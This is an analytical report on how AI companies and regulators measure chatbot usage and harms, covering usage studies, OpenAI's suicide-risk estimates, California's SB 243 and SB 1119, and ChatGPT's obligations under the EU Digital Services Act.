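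An employer's own records are better evidence of changes in employment than chats are. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the company was hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions as its use of AI agents grew. Nobody could have learned this from chats, though Anthropic is not a typical employer. The June edition concludes that Claude's economic impact will show up in employment and productivity statistics as much as in usage logs.

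Ordinary harms are even harder to measure. According to the appendix, a model told to find a problem in every conversation will find one. Cluster titles can also be exaggerated, as when routine legal guidance is labeled "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic strongly advises against using the clusters to measure how often harms occur, and recommends a classifier with fixed options instead, including "nothing notable". A regulator would still need to know how well the classifier agreed with human judges on the particular harm, and how large the sample was. If one message in a million encouraged self-harm, a sample the size of Signals would contain such a message about once every ten months. OpenAI's figures on users' mental health came from a separate exercise.

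Each company also has data only on its own users. Technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT use to about 5% in the year to July 2025, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to specialised tools. Those tools include OpenAI's own and competitors' products, so the decline is weak evidence of how much programming people do with AI. Neither company's data covers open models that people run on their own computers.

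### Selective publication and outside checks

The companies choose the questions, the dates and the headlines of these studies. Constellation Research's *OpenAI takes stab at gauging productivity gains, AI economic impact* points out that technology vendors have long published research to show that their products raise productivity, and that this research has "some element of marketing". It can still be sound, but readers have good reason to check the evidence behind the headlines.

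OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which introduced the first country-by-country Signals data, reports that users are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT perform a task at work as outside work. This is a difference between settings, although the title suggests that people have moved over time from asking ChatGPT questions to having it do things. A year earlier, Chatterji and colleagues had found that asking was growing faster than doing.

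OpenAI also publishes only some measures of how widely ChatGPT is used. Its maps rank countries by messages per person, and the regional charts in its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) show growth relative to July 2023. A government cannot work out from either how many of its citizens use ChatGPT, though EU law has made OpenAI publish a user count for ChatGPT's search feature.

Chatterji and colleagues published most of their classifier's instructions and its results on 100,000 WildChat messages, so other researchers can test whether it sorts chats sensibly. But those researchers cannot draw a new sample of ChatGPT messages to check the 27% figure.

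Anthropic went further in spring 2026 by letting groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of Claude, each covering about 250,000 conversations from consumer accounts (Anthropic, 2026). The Stanford group found that over half of conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. This finding is relevant to a regulator concerned about bad advice, though Claude itself classified which tasks were consequential.

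The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. The company could review their work only for user privacy, information that might help people break its rules, confidential information and accuracy. In each study, it altered or removed clusters covering less than 5% of the conversations reviewed, and it told the researchers why. Most of these clusters described how users got around its safeguards. Anthropic also withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading clusters.

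The outside groups had real independence in choosing questions, but the programme isn't replication. Anthropic picked groups it already knew, ran every analysis itself and had the final say on what data to share. No outsider saw a conversation, so none could check whether a cluster's description was fair. Anthropic agrees that companies can't study AI's effects alone and says that "real oversight needs external researchers". It says it keeps the conversations on its own servers for privacy reasons. It found the programme slow and demanding to run, and is considering whether it has the resources to expand it.

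### Regular or compulsory reporting

Both series are voluntary, and either company could stop at any time. Anthropic published the index in January, March and June 2026 but had not updated the index's dashboard again by mid-November, although it published other studies of Claude's use in that time.

Existing proposals lend support to regular statistics but do not amount to a draft law. Partnership on AI includes publishing total usage among the practices it assesses. The user-based threshold suggested in the report to California's governor would work only if developers counted their users consistently.

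A legal duty to report could fix several of the faults described above. It could set one definition of work and one unit of counting, require figures for business accounts and the API, and prevent a company from ceasing to publish a statistic when the trend becomes awkward. The computing would cost little. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about $490 per million. Most of the effort in Anthropic's pilot went into designing and reviewing new questions for each study, and a standard set of questions would avoid much of that.

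The main commercial objection to publishing usage data is that rivals would learn from it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that competition discourages companies from releasing such data even when publication would serve the public, because the data could show rivals who their users are. The objection has some merit. OpenAI's August release shows that more than one in ten messages in Brazil and Colombia involve images or other media, which is useful to anyone planning to sell an image generator there. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) concluded from the falling share of work use on consumer accounts that more personal use could help OpenAI sell advertising, but could also make employees less likely to persuade their companies to buy business subscriptions.

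But OpenAI published both figures voluntarily, so it is hard to argue that broad shares of use are too sensitive to disclose. The companies are more careful with quantities. Anthropic gives the amount of computing behind each type of output only relative to the median conversation, and OpenAI ranks countries without giving their totals, though it did disclose in 2025 that its consumer users were sending 2.6 billion messages a day. A law could require companies to publish the shares and to report country totals and business use to a regulator in confidence.

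## Companion chatbots and California's reports on suicide and self-harm

OpenAI's estimates of how many ChatGPT users are in distress are much closer to what a health regulator needs than its usage studies are. OpenAI published the estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), two months after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued the company over his suicide. California has since passed SB 243, which will make chatbot companies report how often they refer users to crisis services, and SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which requires audits of how those companies protect children.

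### OpenAI's three estimates

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The last column uses the weekly user count that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced earlier that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the same totals for the first two rows. Some people show more than one kind of sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. Multiplying a row by 52 would not give a correct yearly total either, because many of the same people presumably come back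 each week.

OpenAI defined each problem in a detailed guide, which it calls a taxonomy, and had outside mental health experts review the definitions. Its system then flagged conversations that showed signs of these problems. The quality of such a system depends on its precision (the share of flagged conversations that are real cases) and its recall (the share of real cases that it flags). OpenAI explains that it has to accept some false alarms to get useful recall, but it doesn't give a figure for precision or recall. It calls its figures for how common the problems are initial estimates that may change materially as its methods improve.

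For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

These are estimates of distress among people who use ChatGPT, and most of that distress may have nothing to do with the chatbot. A regulator would also want to know how often ChatGPT responds badly to people at risk. OpenAI did not publish that rate. It said only that the rate of responses falling short of its standards on suicide and self-harm had dropped by an estimated 65% since an August version of its model. That could be a drop from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

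OpenAI did publish scores from a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which the new model met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time and the previous one 77%. ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time, apparently by subtracting the new score from 100. But OpenAI had picked conversations likely to produce bad answers, and it warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. The mistake is understandable because OpenAI gave no rate for ordinary use.

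Experts do not always agree on whether a response is good. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with each other between 71% and 77% of the time. Any official standard for a "bad response" would have to account for this disagreement.

OpenAI does not appear to have updated the three shares. Its *Update on mental health-related work* describes new tests that simulate long conversations. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that in August 2026 the company launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 and began to include tests of its behaviour with minors in its system cards. Test scores cannot show whether distress among users is rising or falling. OpenAI also released its first report on teenagers' use of the chatbot that autumn, as Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026) noted. ChatGPT had more than a billion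 weekly users by September 2026, so an unchanged 0.15% would now be at least 1.5 million people, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the share has changed.

### What SB 243 will collect

Governor Newsom signed SB 243 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) two weeks before OpenAI published its estimates. The act defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service bots, most video game characters and simple voice assistants. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, a general chatbot such as ChatGPT probably qualifies even though its developer does not sell it as a companion. The operator is whoever makes the chatbot platform available to users in California, which may be the model's developer or another company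 that has built an app on the model.

An operator must have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol has to include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. From 1 July 2027 the operator must also report each year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's public health department, on three things:

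- how many crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year;
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal thoughts expressed by users;
- its protocols for preventing the chatbot from responding about suicidal thoughts or actions.

The office must post data from these reports on its website. The first reports will cover 2026, so operators should already be counting.

To protect privacy, the act bars reports from containing any personal information about users and allows them to include "only the information listed". The second rule also excludes an operator's number of users, which would put its referrals in context, though the operator could publish that number elsewhere. The act tells operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the results are not on the list, so the state would not receive a share like OpenAI's 0.15% even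 if an operator calculated one.

The count is also vaguely defined. It covers referrals, so one person who returns in crisis twenty times may add twenty to the total. The act does not specify whether operators should count only Californian users. Two companies could reasonably count differently and publish figures that only appear comparable.

SB 243 gives the Office of Suicide Prevention no power to check an operator's count or fine the operator. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but a user would probably struggle to prove injury from an inaccurate annual report. The Federal Trade Commission can demand more detailed information from chatbot companies, but it does not have to publish what it receives.

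The operator of the hypothetical chatbot that contributes to serious self-harm by 100 people a week would have to report its referrals under SB 243, but it still would not have to report the injuries.

### What a count of referrals can hide

Suppose an operator has 1,000,000 users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are at risk of suicide, the same share as in OpenAI's estimate. Its detector correctly flags 90% of the users at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Each flagged user gets one referral.

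- Correct referrals: 90% of 1,500, or 1,350.
- Mistaken referrals: 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985.
- Total: 11,335, of which about 12% are correct.

This detector is better than the 12% makes it seem. When a condition is rare, even a small error rate among people without it can produce more false alarms than there are real cases. OpenAI makes the same point, using medical tests for rare diseases as an example. An operator has good reason to accept many false alarms, because a mistaken referral only shows someone a hotline number they do not need, while missing a person at risk could lead to a death.

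The trouble starts when the state publishes the total. The table compares four operators with the same users and different detectors.

| Operator | At-risk users recognised | Others wrongly flagged | Referrals reported | At-risk users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 11,335 | 150 |
| B | 50% | 1% | 10,735 | 750 |
| C | 90% | 0.2% | 3,347 | 150 |
| D | 20% | 0.2% | 2,297 | 1,200 |

A and B make the same number of mistaken referrals, but A issues 600 more referrals than B, all to people who needed them. A newspaper that treated referrals as a measure of danger would rank A as worse than B, and D as the best, although D misses four in five of the people at risk. C's detector raises fewer false alarms than A's, so C issues 70% fewer referrals than A while helping the same number of people.

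The total also changes little when the number of users in danger changes. If A's at-risk users fell by half, from 1,500 to 750, its count would fall by only about 6%, to roughly 10,670, and a public health official would hardly notice the improvement.

An operator that wants to report fewer referrals can make its detector less sensitive. Doing so could breach the duty to refer users who express suicidal thoughts, but the report would not reveal it. Companies also adjust these settings for other reasons. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block harmful content, usually because its classifier had underestimated how serious the content was, and said it was tuning the thresholds. Such a change could sharply raise or lower a year's referrals.

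The 1% false alarm rate is only an illustration, and real detectors may do better. If OpenAI's 0.15% is simply the share of users its system flagged, the system's false alarm rate cannot have been much above 0.15%. But a system that triggers referrals may well be more sensitive than one OpenAI uses for statistics, because a missed case would do much more harm.

### Figures that would make the count usable

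The number of users is the easiest figure to add, and OpenAI already announces its own. With it, the office could at least distinguish a large operator from one with an over-sensitive detector. If the office also had the detector's two rates, it could estimate the number of people at risk. For operator A, it would subtract 1% of all users (10,000) from the 11,335 referrals and divide the remaining 1,335 by the difference between 90% and 1%, which gives 1,500 people.

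That calculation is sensitive to small errors in the false alarm rate. If the true rate were 0.9%, a difference of only a tenth of a percentage point, the same method would give about 2,620 people at risk, or 75% more. As OpenAI warned, small differences in measurement have large effects when cases are this rare.

A safer method would be for clinicians to read a random sample of the conversations that led to referrals. In a sample of 1,000 from operator A, they would find about 119 correct referrals, which implies roughly 1,350 overall. At-risk users the system missed are much harder to find by sampling, because only about one in 6,600 of A's unflagged users is at risk and even a large random sample might include none of them. To estimate its detection rate, an operator would have to test the system on conversations where it already knows whether the user is at risk.

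Sampling also requires people to read some of the most private conversations on the service, and reviewers may be in short supply. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must review. ChatGPT's consumer users were sending 2.6 billion messages a day in mid-2025. At OpenAI's rate of 0.05%, about 1.3 million messages a day would show signs of suicidal thoughts. A yearly sample of a few thousand would add little to the reviewers' work.

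Outside testers can supply some of the missing evidence. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), from the Youth AI Safety Institute at the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its teen version. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought it should have made. If operator A's detector missed the same share, it would miss at least 375 of its 1,500 at-risk users instead of 150. The comparison is rough, because testers write their prompts to probe for weaknesses and real teenagers may express themselves differently.

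The same researchers found that alerts to parents were unreliable. They discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating from more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports the total in its title, and adds that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. The institute receives some of its funding from companies whose products it tests, though it states that it alone controls the results. An official detection rate, with a published method, would give both sides better evidence.

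Outcomes are the hardest thing to measure. An operator could count how many people tapped a hotline link without recording who they were, but it would seldom know whether the call helped, and a hotline or hospital might not know that a chatbot had been involved. Even a rough measure of how many people followed up a referral would be useful, because a referral can only protect people who act on it.

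### What Adam's Law keeps private

SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, covers companion chatbots that users under 18 can access. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to limit children's use to two hours a day unless a parent changes the setting, and to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from encouraging self-harm or simulating romantic interest in a child. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. Operators must also produce several documents, most of which will not be made public.

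| Document | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment for child users | Before each new or substantially modified chatbot, from July 2027 | The operator keeps it; no duty to file or publish |
| Child safety policy, in general terms | From July 2027, with updates as needed | The public |
| Summary of an independent audit | Within 30 business days of the operator receiving the audit | The Attorney General |
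| High-level summary of the audit | Within 90 days of the operator receiving it | The public |
| Full audit report | On request, "for cause" | The Attorney General, in confidence |

The first audits are due by 1 January 2029, or before launch for chatbots released after that date. Further audits are due every two years and before any major change that increases the risk to children.

Accounts of the law differ on whether operators have to file these audits, because legislators changed the rule several times. In April 2026, the bill provided for annual audits and public reporting by the Attorney General, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A later fiscal analysis by the California Legislature listed a process for qualified researchers among the Attorney General's tasks. At one stage, auditors would have had to send every report to the Attorney General within 90 days, according to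 the official digests in CalMatters' legislative database (2026). Legislators removed the annual public report and then the routine filing of audit reports. The final act also gives researchers no role. GovBuddy's introduction to the act still describes the annual report, although the text of the act below it contradicts this.

The Attorney General now routinely receives the operator's summary of the audit. A company officer must attest that the summary is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The California State Senate announced that audit "findings" would go to the Attorney General, which is correct only if "findings" means this summary.

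The act also contains two versions of the audit section. The second applies if another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by 1 January 2027. Newsom has signed that bill, as Ramos reported in September. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for them. Both versions have the same filing rules, but the second doesn't require the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. It also omits the list of what the report must reveal about the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The legislature presumably left these out because it expected AB 1405 to deal with auditors' conduct.

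The act does not define "for cause". The Attorney General may need evidence of a problem before requesting the full report, the document most likely to contain such evidence. That evidence could come from the summary or from public complaints, which the Attorney General must have a system for receiving by 2028. An operator can redact trade secrets and personal information from the full report if it explains the basis for doing so.

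The most surprising omission is that an operator has no duty to tell the state when it knows a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot. The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, and preserve the relevant chats for at least three years. A parent can report the case, but a regulator who wants to count such cases across the industry will have to ask each operator.

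Still, the audits could fill part of the gap in SB 243. Each audit must describe the operator's tests of its protections, and the summary for the Attorney General must cover the auditor's findings on that subject. If an operator has tested how reliably it detects children at risk, the Attorney General should learn something about the result. But the operator's referral count goes to a different office, and neither law requires the two offices to combine the information.

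Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, and those that bar children altogether don't need one. According to the legislature's fiscal analysis, one estimate put the number of companion chatbot apps worldwide at more than 100, but the number of operators in California was unknown. Many of the specialised companion apps are probably below the revenue threshold, so the audits will begin with large general-purpose services such as ChatGPT.

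Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. This penalty is easier to apply when a chatbot encourages self-harm than when a company skips an audit, because it is unclear which children a skipped audit affected. Families can sue over actual harm caused by failures in crisis support, default settings or the chatbot's behaviour, but not over a missing audit.

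### OpenAI's support and the case for confidentiality

OpenAI backed SB 1119 before it passed and urged Governor Newsom to sign it. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, sees the negotiation as a change in how the company deals with state AI laws and suggests the act could become a national standard. In a letter to the governor, OpenAI's vice president for global policy, Ann O'Leary, praised the act's "meaningful accountability" but looked forward to chances to "improve key provisions" as the state implements it.

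The support is probably sincere in part, but it is also convenient, because OpenAI already had some of what the act requires. It had launched its teen version, with parental controls and crisis alerts, two weeks before the final vote. Altman had also reportedly contacted Newsom about the bill. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman tried to lobby Gavin Newsom* reported that it was unclear whether he had any part in the changes, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly in the week before the bill passed. The timing alone does not show that OpenAI got the filing rule weakened.

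In the act itself, the legislature justified secrecy as necessary "to protect proprietary information of companies subject to an audit". This is reasonable for a full report, which may describe unreleased products and the internal design of safety systems, but much less convincing for a detection rate or a number of users. Knowing that a rival detects 90% of users at risk would not help a company build a better detector.

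Companies have a stronger objection to publishing rates when each measures them differently. A developer that searches more thoroughly for signs of distress will find more of them, and its service may then appear the most dangerous. OpenAI voluntarily published its rates in 2025 despite this risk, and headlines followed about a million suicidal users. If the state required rates from every company, it would need to set the definitions and test conversations, and operators could give it the exact thresholds in confidence. Companies might still challenge a broader duty on free speech grounds.

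### New York's companion law

New York regulated AI companions slightly earlier than California, with a law that took effect in November 2025. As enacted, it requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

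New York's law does not require a yearly report. The state therefore avoids misleading referral counts, but its attorney general must learn of a faulty protocol from a complaint, a news story or an investigation. California officials can at least use the reports to decide which operators to contact first, such as one with millions of users and no reported referrals.

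## ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the European Union adopted in 2022, regulates online services that carry other people's content or help users find it. Its strictest duties depend on a service's number of users, which California's SB 243 does not require chatbot companies to report. Under the DSA, platforms and search engines must publish their average number of monthly EU users at least every six months. Once a service reaches 45 million, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate it as "very large". The company must then assess the risks its service creates for users and society, undergo audits and open some of its data to researchers.

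The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes it as the first generative AI service to reach that level. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

### How a user count led to regulation

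OpenAI publishes an EU count only for ChatGPT search, the feature that looks things up on the web.

| Period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The two earliest figures are in The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the third is in Jahangir (2025), *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*. The Commission acted on the March 2026 figure, which Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* (2026) reports. The newest count, in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, came after the designation and is more than four times the threshold.

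OpenAI reported more than 45 million EU users in October 2025, but the Commission took another ten months to act. It first had to decide whether a chatbot could be a search engine. The Digital Services Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format.

Companies calculate these numbers themselves, and PPC Land (2026) points out that the Commission publishes them without endorsing the method. The method could matter for a service near the threshold, such as the games platform Roblox, which declared 46.6 million users, but it hardly matters for ChatGPT.

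The bigger weakness of the trigger is that it depends on web search. A companion app with 60 million EU users that never searches the web would not fit the definition of a search engine, even if many of those users were lonely teenagers. It might count as a platform if people used it to share characters or stories with the public, but private conversations alone would probably not be enough.

### What OpenAI must produce, and who sees it

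The Commission and Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, both supervise ChatGPT under the act. The Irish regulator has a role because OpenAI's main EU company is in Dublin.

| Duty | Who sees the result | When |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | Both regulators in full; the public in an edited version | First due January 2027, then yearly and before any new feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks |
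| Measures to reduce those risks (Article 35) | The same | Alongside the risk assessment |
| Independent audit, with OpenAI's response (Article 37) | The same | First due about January 2028, then yearly |
| Searchable archive of advertisements (Article 39) | The public | From January 2027 |
| Data access (Article 40) | Regulators and vetted researchers | On request, from January 2027 |
| Report on content moderation, with user numbers for each EU country (Articles 15, 24 and 42) | The public | First due about March 2027, then at least every six months |

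The risk assessment must cover illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public security, children, and users' physical and mental well-being. This list includes many of the ordinary harms missing from California's SB 53, but not effects on jobs, energy or water. It sets no minimum number of victims.

Article 34 does not require any particular statistic, so OpenAI could describe the danger to suicidal users at length without giving the share of conversations in which ChatGPT answered them badly. Regulators can ask for that share, because they can demand data to check compliance. Part of the act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, also lets them make a company explain how it designed and tested its algorithms. They could therefore ask OpenAI for the precision and recall of its system for detecting distress, figures the company left out of its 2025 estimates.

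Slaughter and May expect that the duty to assess new features in advance will burden AI developers more than older services, because developers change their models often and have little guidance on how to assess them. Laureline Lemoine, of the consultancy AWO, told Jahangir that companies that fail to plan for the duty may release features later in Europe.

The public will see OpenAI's risk assessments much later than regulators will. A company must publish its risk assessment within three months of receiving its yearly audit, and the first audit comes a year after the duties begin. According to the European Commission's *Q&A audit reports under Digital Services Act*, companies need not publish their first year's assessment, although the Commission encourages them to. OpenAI could therefore keep its January 2027 assessment private and publish nothing until spring 2028.

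### What OpenAI can keep out of the public version

Under Article 42, OpenAI can remove material from the published reports if publication might reveal confidential information, create serious security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. It must send the complete reports to both regulators, with reasons for each removal. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA* contains the article's text.

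The Commission interprets the confidentiality ground narrowly. Information qualifies only if few people know it, disclosing it is likely to cause serious harm, and the interest in secrecy deserves protection when weighed against the public's interest in knowing. The company must black out removed passages so readers can see how much is missing. Vague or unsupported claims of confidentiality do not count, and the Commission can treat excessive redaction as a breach of the act.

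Disclosing the percentage of suicidal users that OpenAI's system detects would probably not meet the test of serious harm, so OpenAI could not redact that figure if the assessment included it. It could still redact the detector's exact settings.

Under California's SB 53, the developer keeps the complete version, but EU regulators have both versions and can compare them. The Commission can also impose larger fines, up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. For a company at SB 53's revenue threshold, that would be $30 million, compared with SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation.

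### Content moderation reports

OpenAI already publishes a yearly report under the act's basic rules, which apply to online services of almost any size. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read the figures, which companies must enter in the Commission's standard templates. The figures cover orders from authorities, complaints from users and the company's own enforcement. No EU authority ordered OpenAI to act against illegal content in 2025.

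Even figures reported in a standard template can be confusing. OpenAI files warnings to users under "suspension", so someone who read only the tables would overestimate how many people it suspended. It also calculates the median response time for a broad category from the medians of the subcategories, without weighting them by the number of reports. If one subcategory had 1,000 reports with a median of two hours, and another had only two reports with a median of 100 hours, the figure for the whole category would be 51 hours, although a typical report took about two.

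The reports also count OpenAI's actions on content, so they omit the many ordinary harms that never lead to any action. If ChatGPT gives a distressed user dangerous advice and nobody notices or complains, the conversation does not appear in the tables.

From 2027, OpenAI must report at least twice a year and include average monthly users for each EU country. This will give governments a figure missing from OpenAI's own usage studies, at least for search. The act also requires very large platforms, but not search engines, to report the number and language skills of their human moderators, so OpenAI's reports may not show whether it has anyone who can review a complaint in Latvian, for example.

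### Advertisements beside conversations

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European markets a week before the designation. The archive must record each advertisement's content, who paid for it, when it ran, how many people it reached and the main criteria for targeting particular groups.

Advertisers on ChatGPT supply "context hints", which describe the conversations where their products may be relevant. A maker of sleeping pills, for example, might ask for its ads to appear in chats about insomnia. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, argues that OpenAI should have to publish these hints, because they would show whether companies can target people who are describing an illness or a failing marriage. She expects OpenAI to reply that hints describe conversations, while the act's disclosure rule covers only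 groups of people. That reply stays close to the act's wording, but for the advertiser's purposes, people who discuss their insomnia are a group. The Commission could settle the question with guidelines.

### Chats that do not search the web

The Commission has only briefly explained in public why it classifies ChatGPT as a search engine. It called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to users' prompts, "including by searching the web". Tobias Mast, a legal scholar, considered the classification reasonable but noted in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026) that the Commission had not yet published its decision. It is unclear whether the stricter duties cover conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web.

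On the narrow view, the act's obligations mostly do not cover ChatGPT conversations that go beyond search. Drawing on reporting by Politico, *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) suggests that the act should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but perhaps not when the user goes on to discuss whom to vote for. The Commission has divided services this way before, designating Snapchat for its social network but not its private messages, and WhatsApp for its public Channels feature.

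Joan Barata, a law professor in Porto, would have defined search even more narrowly. He told Jahangir before the designation that helping people search is different from writing elaborate answers, even if those answers started with a search. On that view, much of what ChatGPT search does would not count as search.

The case for broader coverage rests on Article 34, which requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the chat function could be a related system. Even if it isn't, they think the assessment must examine the underlying model, because its training and design affect which sources ChatGPT selects and how it presents them. The Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission's investigative powers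 also extend to "any related system".

OpenAI's 2025 report lists ChatGPT and ChatGPT Search among the services it covers. This suggests the company accepts the basic rules for its chat interface, but the listing does not commit OpenAI to the stricter ones.

The broader view is easier to apply. People choose when to open a private message on Snapchat, but ChatGPT triggers searches automatically. For example, if a user asked which parties want to cap rents, ChatGPT would search. If the user then asked, "So who should I vote for?", it might answer from the conversation so far, without searching again. Under the narrow view, OpenAI would have to assess the first answer but could ignore the second, even though the second depends on the first and is more likely to sway the vote.

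The dispute also affects how much OpenAI must report about self-harm under the act. Many conversations about suicide probably involve no web search. If the act's duties cover only search, OpenAI's assessment of users' mental well-being could leave out most of the people counted in its estimates of suicide risk.

Classifying ChatGPT as a platform would have caused a different problem. Platforms are generally not liable for user uploads they don't know about, and Stan argues that giving a chatbot this protection would imply that someone else wrote its answers. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is on X. MLex reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether it regards search and chat as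 one service or two, and whether splitting them would leave gaps.

### How the duties have worked since 2023

The first 19 very large services, mainly social networks, shops and search engines, came under the stricter rules in August 2023. By August 2026 the Commission had fined X and the online marketplaces Temu and AliExpress a total of €870 million.

Temu's case is the most relevant to risk assessments. The Commission fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks from illegal products on its site. In preliminary findings a year earlier, the Commission had criticised Temu for relying on general industry information instead of details of its own marketplace. Critics of the act's reporting system often complain that companies write generic assessments, and in this case the regulator agreed. An OpenAI assessment that discussed the dangers of chatbots in general, without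 figures from ChatGPT, would be open to the same objection.

Enforcement can also be slow. The Commission opened proceedings against Temu five months after designating it, but took two years from the designation to reach a decision. At that pace, a decision on ChatGPT would come in August 2028, by which time OpenAI would probably have replaced the models it assessed in January 2027.

Audits should catch weak assessments sooner, but each company chooses its own auditor, and an auditor that hopes to be rehired the next year has some reason to be lenient. However, the Commission sees the full audit report, so it can check the auditor's work against the company's data.

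Publication has been slow as well. The European Commission refused a September 2023 request for X's first risk assessment, and X did not publish a redacted version until November 2024. The Commission defended its refusal to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, by arguing that early release could interfere with investigations and audits, and that companies might put less in their reports if they expected outsiders to read them.

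In May 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in the Commission's refusal to release the report, according to her *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026). She objected to the Commission's blanket presumption of secrecy and its failure to examine the report itself, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*. The Commission did not follow her recommendation to reconsider. Its worry about candour is serious, but it is a reason to withhold particular passages, which the act already allows companies to do.

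Researchers have struggled to get data, although Article 40 lets them ask a company directly for public information, such as posts on a social network. The Commission found that X had obstructed such requests with restrictive eligibility rules, slow reviews and tight quotas, and had blocked researchers from collecting public data with automated tools. The decision bars platforms from rejecting researchers because of their affiliation or location (Digital Watch, *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*).

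Researchers need a regulator's approval to access non-public data. In Germany, the national regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and researchers had withdrawn six of them, PPC Land reports. Eight applications are too few to judge the system, and the detailed procedure, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), dated only from July of that year. But there are difficulties beyond Germany too. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025), by a group of academics, describes significant legal, technical and organisational barriers. Ireland may become a bottleneck because its regulator makes the final decision on requests to every very large service based there and already expects a high volume.

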